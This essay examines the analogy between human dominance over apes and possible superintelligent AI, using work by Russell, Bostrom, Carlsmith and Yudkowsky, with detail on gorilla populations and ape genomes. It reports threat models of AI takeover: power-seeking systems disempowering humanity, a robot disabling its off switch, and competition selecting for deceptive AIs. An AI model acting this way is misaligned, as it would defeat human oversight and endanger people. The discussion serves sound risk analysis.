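# Human dominance over other animals as an analogy for superintelligent AI

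## The argument and the terms it uses

Human dominance over other animals is a common analogy in the debate about superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking that matter. Gorillas and chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival in the wild now depends mostly on whether people clear their forests, hunt them or protect them. The argument is that people have this power because they are smarter, and that if they build machines much smarter than themselves, their own survival may come to depend mostly on what those machines do.

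Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep control in a world with machines more intelligent than they are. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "second species argument" for the claim that building AI smarter than humans makes humans the second most powerful species. Alan Turing had already raised the worry in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, which Russell quotes in *If We Succeed* (2022). Turing told the audience to expect machines to take control at some stage.

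In steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans control the fate of the other apes.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent than the other apes.
3. AI may come to exceed humans in intelligence by a comparable margin.
4. So AI may come to control the fate of humans.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a version of the argument that uses chimpanzees and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". One reason for caution is that premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion still false. The step from apes to machines rests on an unstated assumption that a gap in intelligence would have the same effect between AI and humans as it had between humans and apes. How plausible that assumption is depends a good deal on what its terms mean.

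### Intelligence, control and fate

Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He doesn't think the variety of these abilities rules out comparison, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

Carlsmith explicitly excludes "achieving objectives" from what he means by intelligence, though AI research settled on a definition close to that. As Russell explains it, the better a machine is at choosing actions likely to bring about what it is aiming for, the more intelligent it is. This is a sensible definition for an engineer, but in the ape argument it would reduce premise 2 to the claim that humans get their way with apes because they are good at getting their way. Premise 3 would assume most of what the argument is meant to prove. With Carlsmith's narrower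 meaning, premise 2 is a causal claim that could be wrong. Perhaps human power comes mainly from something else, such as cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits, improves and passes on.

Critics have noticed how often the word goes undefined. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla illustrates helplessness without establishing which abilities would make people helpless. Brock argues that anyone who wants to draw the conclusion has to identify what the machine can do and explain how this becomes power over people who may oppose it. That demand seems fair, and the more careful defenders try to meet it. When Carlsmith moves from the general picture to the argument he defends, he names the abilities: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He adds that the AI must make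 and carry out plans, and must understand fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people.

Control here means the power to decide what happens to another group. Russell similarly defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Control comes in degrees, and Carlsmith points out that human control over other species still has limits. It can also be unintentional. A mining company can determine the future of a gorilla population by choosing where to dig, even if its managers have never thought about gorillas. No single person holds this control. The most powerful human actors are groups with technology, such as countries and companies, and "AI" in the conclusion could likewise mean one system, many copies of it, or a population of different systems that run their own organisations.

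"Fate" is the slipperiest word in the list, because it can refer to three different things:

- **Survival:** whether the group goes on existing.
- **Wellbeing:** how well its members live.
- **Control:** who decides what happens to the group.

Welfare and control over one's own life often don't go together. A zoo animal may be safe and well fed but unable to decide anything important about its life. Russell describes a human version, in which machines run all of civilisation and people gradually become enfeebled, like the lotus eaters of Greek myth. Everyone in this future is alive and probably comfortable. People might let this happen even against the machines' advice, because effort is tiring and they may prefer systems that help a little too much. The reverse is just as possible, since a nation that governs itself can cause its own famine.

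The ape argument concludes that AI would control humanity's fate. Whether humans survive and live well depends on how the AI then acts, so a writer who moves straight from "AI would control our fate" to "AI would kill us" has skipped a step. One premise of Carlsmith's main argument is that AI systems permanently disempower more or less all of humanity. A separate premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He assumes that humans should want to avoid losing power to systems that have escaped their control, but not that it is always good for humans to keep power.

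### What the analogy has to establish

An argument from analogy infers that two cases that are alike in some respects are also alike in a further one. If a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by acting on a receptor that people also have, researchers may expect it to lower blood pressure in people. It doesn't matter that rats have tails and people don't, but the inference would fail if people lacked the receptor or broke the drug down before it could act. The cases must share the cause that produced the result, and no difference between them can stop that cause from working in the new case. A difference that weakens the inference is called a disanalogy.

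In the ape argument, the proposed shared cause is a large gap in intelligence. Carlsmith considers the most important disanalogy to be that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will be able to control many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it. He adds that whether this control will be good enough is a further question. The disanalogy gives a reason to think that people, unlike apes, may be able to choose whether they face a much more intelligent opponent at all, but no reason to think that they could hold their own against one.

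Other differences make the inference stronger. People can copy and edit software far more easily than brains, and a computer can fill a warehouse because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. An AI that matched a person in every mental ability would also have these advantages, and early humans had no comparable advantages over other apes. Listing differences between apes and AI therefore shows little without explaining whether each one strengthens or weakens the inference.

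The comparison can also support claims of very different strength, and a good deal of the disagreement about it comes from mixing them up.

The most modest claim is that human dominance is a precedent. At least once, a species came to control the fate of its physically stronger relatives, largely by thinking better. If that is right, such dominance is possible, however many counterexamples there are.

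A far more ambitious claim is that, as a general law, when two parties differ greatly in intelligence, the smarter one controls the other. As a counterexample, Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A defender can reply that the law applies only above some threshold of ability, which humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. This may well be true, but humans are the only living species to have crossed it, so the evidence for the amended law is a single case.

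Most people want to know how likely AI is to come to control what happens to humans. Forecasting this doesn't require a general law. Human dominance over other animals is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the forecast depends mostly on facts about AI that the comparison with animals can't provide, such as how companies train it, what they allow it to do and how quickly it improves.

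### The missing premise about aims

The four steps don't cover what the AI would be trying to do, so their conclusion is consistent with a superintelligence that runs the world entirely for the benefit of humans. Concluding that AI would harm human survival or wellbeing requires another premise, that the AI in control would have aims whose pursuit is bad for people. This premise usually refers to misaligned AI, which has aims that differ from those its makers or users intended.

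Russell's case for this premise does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious. In his account, people give a machine a fixed objective that does not completely and correctly specify what they care about, and a highly competent machine then pursues that objective as given. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, also treats an AI's aims separately from its ability. Its *The Problem* (2024) has one heading for the claim that AI will not stop at human ability and another for the claim that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

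Carlsmith adds a reason to expect conflict, which is that power is useful for a very wide range of objectives, so an AI that plans well would by default have a reason to gain and keep it. He contrasts such an AI, which would actively work against people trying to stop it, with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Even so, in 2021 he put the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at only about 5%, and a year later he raised it to above 10%. Someone can find the ape comparison suggestive and still arrive at a fairly low number, because the full argument has several more steps and each of them might fail.

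### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is not yet superintelligent, though it is improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* with tasks that take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software tasks, and a tenfold increase in task length is harder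 to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that the move from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team in the world without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all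 tasks will arrive before 2028.

The group's main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

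Premise 3 requires more than this forecast provides, because an AI that beats every human expert might still be nowhere near as far above humans as humans are above gorillas. MIRI argues that AI is unlikely to stay close to the human level for long, and cites Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has clear rules and a clear winner, which research and politics mostly lack. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that readers of the METR assessment tend to conflate: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The assessment moved Davidson strongly towards an early date on the first question but only moderately towards "yes" on the second, since a shortage of computing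 power for experiments could still slow progress. The "may" in premise 3 looks safe, but justifying a confident "will" would require answering Davidson's second question.

### Which case tests which step

Each of the animal and human cases bears on a particular part of the argument.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Gorillas | Premise 1: how far humans control another ape's fate, and in which sense of "fate" |
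| Chimpanzees | Premise 2: whether small differences in genes and brains bring large gains in power |
| Apes and children on the same tests | Premises 2 and 3: whether "more intelligent" refers to a single scale |
| Stone Age humans | Premise 2: whether a modern brain is enough for dominance |
| The size of the gap | Premise 3: whether the two margins are comparable |
| Emus, mosquitoes and rats | The general law that the smarter party wins |
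| Ants | The step from control to harm: whether a far more capable party has reason to trade |
| Conquered peoples | Premise 2, where both sides are equally intelligent, and whether people can resist in ways that apes cannot |
| Horses | The step from control to harm: what happens to workers whose labour loses its value |
| Dogs | Whether wellbeing can survive the loss of control |
| Tame foxes | The disanalogy that humans make AI, and with it the premise about aims |

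## Gorillas: how writers use the comparison and what it shows

The gorilla became the standard example through the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. Samuel Butler had compared people living under machines to domestic animals in a letter of 1863, but Bostrom chose a wild ape in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). He observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. If machines came to have better brains than humans, they could become very powerful, and humanity's fate would depend on what they did, as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. The Oxford Martin School, a research centre at his university, used this passage to present the book on its website.

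Bostrom uses the comparison to argue that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence, but he needs other arguments to show that this would be dangerous. In a 2015 radio interview, KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side*, he repeated the gorilla example and then discussed the difficulty of giving computers goals. He said programmers could tell a computer to calculate digits of pi, but nobody knew how to give one the goal of maximising justice or love. In a TED talk the same year, he responded to people who think they could switch off a dangerous AI. He argued that chimpanzees had good reasons to switch humanity off but never managed it, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them.

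In the book's first chapter, Bostrom credits the human brain with making people far better than other species at thinking abstractly, communicating complex thoughts and accumulating information over generations. So if someone objects that culture, not intelligence, gave people power over gorillas, he can reply that intelligence made the culture possible.

### What later writers infer

Russell used the gorilla comparison in 2016, before he had a name for the problem. He wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably be wishing they hadn't. He then explained the danger without referring to apes. A robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Russell proposed building machines that aim to realise human values but are uncertain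 what those values are. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because their reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do something they don't want. He judged the safety problem "feasible but not easy" to solve.

The term "gorilla problem" comes from the fifth chapter of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what people allow them. Russell leaves open whether humans can avoid the same position relative to superintelligent AI. He calls the reason they might fail the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for.

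In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, Russell also uses the comparison with apes to rebut a specific objection. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answers that "smarter than chimpanzees" would then be meaningless too, which would not help animals that survive "only because we deign to allow it". This rebuttal seems to rely only on the fact of human power.

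Ngo (2020) tries to turn the comparison into a proper argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles*. He warns that the short version of the second species argument relies on vague concepts, and defends a longer one with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and they will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He concludes that there is a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. Ord (2020) likewise argues in *The Precipice* that, because humans control their destiny and chimpanzees don't, people who create something more intelligent than themselves should expect to lose that control unless they have a very good plan for keeping it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a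 century at about one in ten.

Others add further premises and reach darker conclusions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from humans' evolutionary success and argues that competition between companies and between armies will select for AIs that deceive people and gain power. On his account, nobody has to give an AI bad goals on purpose, because more careful developers lose ground to less careful ones. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) present MIRI's argument that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The book opens with a chapter on intelligence as humanity's special power, but the extinction claim depends on later chapters about how training produces aims nobody chose and why humans would lose a conflict with AI.

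Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, prefers to compare people to chimpanzees, and he has drawn different lessons from the comparison. In an older interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into very small habitats, and he warned that machines might do the same to people. He discussed the subject again with the biographer Walter Isaacson in an episode of Isaacson's podcast, *The Builders*, released on 20 October 2026 (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). According to a Chinese account of the episode, 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026), Musk found it hard to imagine humans controlling digital intelligence that added up to a million times the biological kind, just as chimpanzees could not give orders to humans. But he also thought that such an AI might have little interest in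 ruling people, since people don't usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. He hoped that an AI built to be curious would want humanity to continue.

Musk was more optimistic still in a 2026 interview with the editor of *The Economist*. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* reports that he called it unlikely that humans would still be in charge in ten years and did not dispute a 10–20% chance that AI would end humanity, but said the most likely outcome was enormous benefit for everyone. A person can therefore accept the whole ape comparison and still expect to live very well. What has happened to real apes can help show whether being left alone in the forest is as safe as Musk suggests.

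### How gorillas fare

Bostrom has sometimes contrasted humans, who dominate the planet, with gorillas "at the edge of annihilation", in the words of The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. That phrase fits some gorillas much better than others. There are two species, western and eastern, each with two subspecies, and the largest subspecies has more than a thousand times as many gorillas as the smallest.

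| Subspecies | Where it lives | Estimated number | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla (western) | Mainly Gabon, the Republic of the Congo and Cameroon | About 362,000 in 2013 | Falling by about 2.7% a year |
| Cross River gorilla (western) | Border of Nigeria and Cameroon | Fewer than 300 | Very small, scattered groups |
| Grauer's gorilla (eastern) | Eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | About 6,800, in an estimate of 2021 | Down from about 16,900 in the 1990s |
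| Mountain gorilla (eastern) | Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1,063, in censuses of 2015–2018 | Rising |

The largest population estimate comes from *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees in Western Equatorial Africa* (Strindberg et al., 2018), which combined surveys from 59 sites. Survey teams rarely see gorillas in dense forest, so they mostly count the nests the animals build to sleep in, and the totals have wide margins of error. If the population has kept falling by 2.7% a year since 2013, a rate that would halve it in about 25 years, roughly 250,000 western lowland gorillas remain in 2026. That is a large number for a great ape, but conservationists class the subspecies as critically endangered because the decline is fast compared with a gorilla's lifespan.

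The title of that paper names the main causes. Hunters shoot gorillas for meat, and a population recovers slowly from even light hunting because a female usually has one infant every four to six years. Ebola has also killed many gorillas; Bermejo and colleagues (2006) estimated that one outbreak in the Republic of the Congo killed about 5,000. Logging and farming remove forest, and logging roads let hunters reach places that used to be days away on foot. About four-fifths of western lowland gorillas live outside protected areas.

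Grauer's gorillas declined because of war and mining. Plumptre and colleagues (2016), in *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate*, describe how armed groups and miners moved into the forests of eastern Congo after the mid-1990s. The miners dig for tin, gold and coltan, an ore of tantalum, which is used in electronics. They work far from farms and markets, so they shoot wild animals for food, including gorillas. Someone who buys a phone may contribute very slightly to a gorilla's death without wishing gorillas any harm or knowing that Grauer's gorillas exist.

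Most of the harm to gorillas is a by-product of people wanting meat, metal, timber or land. A hunter who shoots a gorilla means to kill it, but almost nobody intends the species to decline. One exception came in 2007, when gunmen killed several members of a mountain gorilla family in Congo's Virunga National Park. Investigators suspected people connected with the illegal charcoal trade, who wanted the park's trees and had reason to resent its protection and see the gorillas as an obstacle. Ebola is a different kind of exception, because it can spread through wild apes without any human purpose behind it.

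This weakens Musk's more reassuring version. He may well be right that a superintelligence would not want to rule people, but the miners of eastern Congo harm gorillas without wanting to rule them. An AI's lack of interest in ruling people would protect them only if it also had no use for what they live on, or cared enough to leave it to them.

### The mountain gorillas' recovery

The recovery of mountain gorillas shows that a stronger party can come to treat a weaker one much better. In 1981 only about 250 were left in the Virunga volcanoes, one of the two places where they still live. A census in 2015–2016 found 604 there, and one in 2018 found another 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved them from "critically endangered" to "endangered" on its list of threatened species.

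*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins and colleagues, 2011) compares gorilla groups that received different levels of protection. All the Virunga gorillas benefited from conventional measures such as patrols against poachers. Some groups, which had been accustomed to people for research and tourism, also had guards with them throughout the day and vets who treated them for snare wounds and lung infections. Between 1967 and 2008 these groups grew by 4.1% a year, while the groups with only conventional protection shrank by 0.7% a year. The researchers credit the vets with up to 40% of the difference and think that most of the rest came from better protection against poachers. Nobody assigned the groups at random, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but the difference is large and the mechanism is easy to see.

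The population grew because people spent money and labour on individual animals for decades. Ordinary restraint had not been enough. Much of this work can fairly be called goodwill, though self-interest also helps fund it. Since 2017, Rwanda has charged foreign visitors $1,500 for a permit to spend an hour with a gorilla group. The pandemic, which had nothing to do with the gorillas, stopped tourism in 2020 and wiped out much of that income.

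Musk places some hope in curiosity, but curiosity about gorillas has led people both to kill them and to protect them. In 1921 the American naturalist Carl Akeley led an expedition that killed five mountain gorillas for a museum display in New York. He then campaigned to protect mountain gorillas, and in 1925 the Belgian king created a national park that included their forest.

The guarded gorillas have gained in two of the report's three meanings of "fate", survival and (probably) wellbeing, but not in the third, control. People decide which groups strangers may visit, when a vet sedates a gorilla and where the park ends. Mountain gorillas are also well under 1% of all gorillas. Human kindness has worked best for this small, famous and profitable population, while a far larger one is still declining.

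All this supports the premise that humans control the fate of other apes, though rangers, miners, tourists and ministries have conflicting aims, and the gorillas' future depends on who prevails. The case is also weak evidence about the source of human power. People have better brains than gorillas, but they also have guns, states, world markets and a population of eight billion, and one would expect gorillas to decline whichever of these mattered most.

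### Picture or argument

Carlsmith finds the ape argument suggestive but not airtight, partly because he thinks it debatable whether intelligence, even including culture and technology, best explains human control over other species. He also offers chimpanzees and mice as a counterexample, and he gives most weight to the fact that humans can shape the AI they build. He still thinks that "some worry about playing with fire persists", because intelligent agents have changed the Earth more than almost anything else in its history. People therefore have reason to be careful about creating more of them, whether as machines or as new biological creatures.

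Brock makes a more basic complaint, that the gorilla illustrates helplessness without explaining it. His September 2026 essay, a response to guests on political podcasts, describes how the comparison lets a speaker go from saying that a system is better at a task, to saying that it is generally smarter, to saying that it can pursue a future of its own choosing, without defending either step. He also points out that researchers define intelligence differently. François Chollet, who designs AI benchmarks, defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom means roughly skill at finding means to an end. A system could do well by one standard and poorly by the other. Brock imagines a machine that is superb at selling people things they don't need, and notes that its sales would not show whether it understood what it was doing.

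Defenders can answer that the comparison is there to motivate caution, and that they make the detailed case elsewhere. On the whole the texts bear them out. Bostrom's book has a chapter on the particular abilities that could give an AI power, among them hacking, strategy, social manipulation and technological research. Carlsmith puts the general picture in a section he calls "backdrop" and then argues from six premises, none of which mentions an animal:

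1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use it.
3. Making such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than making ones that do but look attractive to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
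5. This will grow until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Someone who rejects the gorilla comparison still has to say which of these premises is false. The comparison also provides no evidence for the third premise, about how hard it is to control what an AI wants. Brock's demand for an account of the relevant abilities mainly concerns the first and fifth premises.

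The reply works less well for people who use the comparison without the rest of the argument. In the reported interviews, Musk goes more or less directly from the size of the gap to the loss of control, and a listener who hears only that gets an image and a conclusion without the reasoning that connects them. Brock is right to object to this. Even the careful authors run some of the same risk, because far more people will remember the gorilla than will read the six premises, and the comparison makes the outcome look more certain than several of these authors think it is.

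## Chimpanzees: whether small differences in genes and brains bring large gains in power

The gorillas' situation shows that humans control another ape's fate. Chimpanzees are a better test of where that power comes from, because they and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to 5.5–6.3 million years ago. Humans have since gone to the Moon, while wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and number a few hundred thousand at most. If the two species differ only slightly in their genes and brains, a slight improvement in a mind might bring an enormous gain in power, and some writers expect AI to make a similar jump. Whether this reasoning holds depends on what counts as a slight difference and how hard the difference was to produce.

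### How much of the DNA differs

DNA is a string of chemical letters of four kinds, and one copy of the human genome has about three billion letters. The claim that humans and chimpanzees share 99% of their DNA dates from before either genome was sequenced. Suntsova and Buzdin (2020), in *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, trace it to early comparisons of the DNA that codes for proteins, which is a small part of the genome.

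*Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) gave the first genome-wide figure for the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. The consortium compared about 2.4 billion letters of one chimpanzee's DNA with the human sequence and found that 1.23% of them differed. Some of those positions also vary among humans or among chimpanzees, so the consortium put the fixed difference between the species at 1.06% or less. About 29% of the proteins the two species share were identical, and a typical protein differed in only two amino acids.

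The 1.23% covers only single-letter differences where the two genomes line up. It leaves out insertions and deletions, which are stretches of DNA that one species has and the other lacks. The Consortium counted about 5 million of these, against 35 million single-letter changes, but each can be many letters long. Varki and Altheide, in *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, therefore put the total difference at about 4%. The Broad Institute, which helped to lead the sequencing, likewise told the public in 2005 that the genomes were 96% identical. The figure for the parts that line up also depends on the method. *MUMmer4*, a 2018 paper about alignment software, gives 1.93%, probably because the software lined up 16% more DNA and counted more small insertions and deletions.

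A much larger figure, about 15%, has circulated since 2025. Earlier ape genomes had gaps, mostly where the DNA repeats itself so often that researchers couldn't tell how the pieces fitted together. Yoo and colleagues filled nearly all of these gaps for six ape species. They report that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to line up with another species' genome or did not match it one to one. For humans and chimpanzees the figure is about 13%, and adding the single-letter differences brings it to roughly 15%. Popular accounts have turned this into the claim that humans and chimpanzees are 15% different.

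That claim mixes two ways of counting. Martin Neukamm, a chemist, gives an example in *Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025). Take two matching stretches of 60 letters that differ in one letter, and suppose that one of them also has an insertion of nine letters. Counting mutations, the difference is 2 in 60, or 3.3%. Counting letters without an identical partner, it is 10 in 60, or 16.7%. Both figures are correct, but a biologist who wants to know how far two lineages have diverged will usually count mutations, because a single copying error can add or remove thousands of letters.

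The larger figure is also less striking when compared with the variation within each species. By the same measure, the two sets of chromosomes that a chimpanzee inherits from its mother and father differ by 8.8%. The two sets in the gorilla that the team sequenced differ by 13.8%, slightly more than a human genome differs from a chimpanzee's. Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design, published the team's chart without the half that contains these comparisons, and restored it after critics noticed. Human genomes also vary in this way. Excluding the sex chromosomes, a second human genome covered only about 94% of the reference human genome in one of the team's alignments, while a chimpanzee genome covered about 89%.

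Some of this difference is real biology, and some appears because the software fails to match repetitive DNA. One referee objected to the measure for this reason, calling it "very difficult to interpret" in the published *Peer Review File*. The referee asked whether, if one species has one copy of a region and another has two, the extra copy should count as a difference in the same way as a region that is missing altogether, and no single percentage can settle that. Around 1% is a fair figure for the difference in DNA that the two species clearly share, and the 13% is better understood as the proportion that is hard to compare.

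### Brains, and some genes that enlarge them

The difference in brains is much easier to see. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, helped develop a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. Using this method, Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2009 that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, fewer than the 100 billion that textbooks used to give.

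| | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | About 1,350 cm³ | About 390 cm³ | 3.5 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | About 28 billion, estimated from brain size | 3 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16 billion | About 7 billion, from one hemisphere | 2.2 |

Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain because it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. But the total number of neurons can't fully explain human abilities. She and her colleagues found about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Fewer than 6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of human planning and language.

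Geneticists have identified a few of the genetic changes that may have enlarged the human cortex. Yoo and colleagues name four gene families that grew by duplication in the human line and that experiments have linked to the expansion of the frontal cortex.

ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene. In 2015 Florio and colleagues put it into the brains of mouse embryos and found that it increased the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. In about half the cases, the normally smooth mouse cortex began to fold. In 2020 Heide and colleagues gave the gene to marmosets (small monkeys), and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved. Xing and colleagues let mice with the gene grow up, and these mice had a larger cortex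 and did better on some tests of flexible memory.

Chimpanzees and gorillas carry broken versions of the gene NOTCH2NL. In the human line, another copying accident repaired it some three or four million years ago. Fiddes and colleagues (2018) found that the working gene delays when stem cells in the developing brain turn into neurons, giving them time to divide more times. When the researchers removed it from small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish, the cells matured sooner.

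These experiments are good evidence that single genes can affect how large a cortex grows. They don't show that a larger cortex would give a chimpanzee human abilities, and no mouse or marmoset with a human gene has come close to having them. Many other genes also affect the brain, and researchers understand only a few of them.

### Why counting letters does not measure difficulty

The length of a genetic change is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. A six-digit code is short, but a thief may need a million attempts to guess it. So even if 1% of the DNA makes the difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist, getting from one to the other may not have been easy.

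Evolution works by trial and error, where the trials are mutations and nearly all of them are useless or harmful. How long a useful mutation takes to appear and spread depends on how many animals are born, how often that mutation occurs, how much it helps, and whether it helps only after some other change has happened. The six million years or so since the human and chimpanzee lineages split amount to about 240,000 generations of 25 years each. Even a population of only 10,000 breeding individuals would have had 2.4 billion births in that time, each with several dozen new mutations, for a total of more than 100 billion mutations. Only those that survived can be seen in the human genome today.

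For example, Florio and colleagues showed in 2016 that the effect of ARHGAP11B on the cortex depends on a change to a single letter, and that a reconstructed version without this change did not multiply the cells. In a count of differences, this is one letter out of 35 million. But it had its effect only because an earlier accident had duplicated part of a gene, leaving a spare copy that could change without damaging the original. Conversely, a single event can duplicate hundreds of thousands of letters with no visible effect. The two copies of the genome in one ordinary gorilla differ by 13.8%.

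Most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees probably do very little. The Consortium attributed most of them to random drift, meaning that they spread by chance and not because they helped. The Broad Institute estimated that up to 3 million fell in genes or other functional DNA. The geneticist Katie Pollard explained in Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* that the two species have essentially the same proteins but use them in somewhat different ways. Much of the DNA outside genes acts as switches that determine when and where a cell makes a protein, so one altered switch can affect a whole organ. Yoo and colleagues think that biologists have given these switches too much credit and duplicated genes too little, but on either view a few changes can matter far more than millions of others.

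The low count does support the more modest conclusion that a fairly short list of changes was enough to produce humans, given everything the common ancestor already had, including eyes, hands, memory and a social life. Similarly, a programmer can sometimes make a large program far more useful by adding a few lines, but only because the rest is already written. The genome comparison can't show whether today's AI already has the equivalent of what the common ancestor had.

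### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

The best-known attempt to draw a lesson for AI from human evolution is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for MIRI. It examines what would happen if AI systems worked on improving AI. Suppose each improvement allows an average of *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is one half, the first improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, and the total never exceeds twice the original gain. If *k* is greater than 1, each round is larger than the one before, and growth continues until something stops it. Yudkowsky expects *k* to be well above 1, and one of his main reasons is how human ancestors evolved.

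Yudkowsky points out that later gains in intelligence do not seem to have taken vastly longer than earlier ones. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*. He calls this "incredibly oversimplified", but thinks a more careful analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. Natural selection is also slow and wasteful, since it works by random mutation and without foresight. If even this process kept producing better minds at a steady rate, he argues, researchers who become better at research as they go should make progress faster and faster.

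Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains "tells us very little", because most of the difference between the two species is almost certainly in how their brains work. An organ's size can change quickly under strong selection, so if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. The usual short version of the argument leaves this out and says that a brain four times as large produced a vast gain in power.

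Yudkowsky draws two narrower conclusions from brain size. First, human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times larger, which counts against the view that each modest gain in thinking needs an exponential increase in computing power. Second, he infers that improvements in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more valuable, in the same way that cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and additional thinking were of little use, one would expect brains to shrink and the body to use the saved energy for something else, such as its immune system, but human ancestors' brains grew instead.

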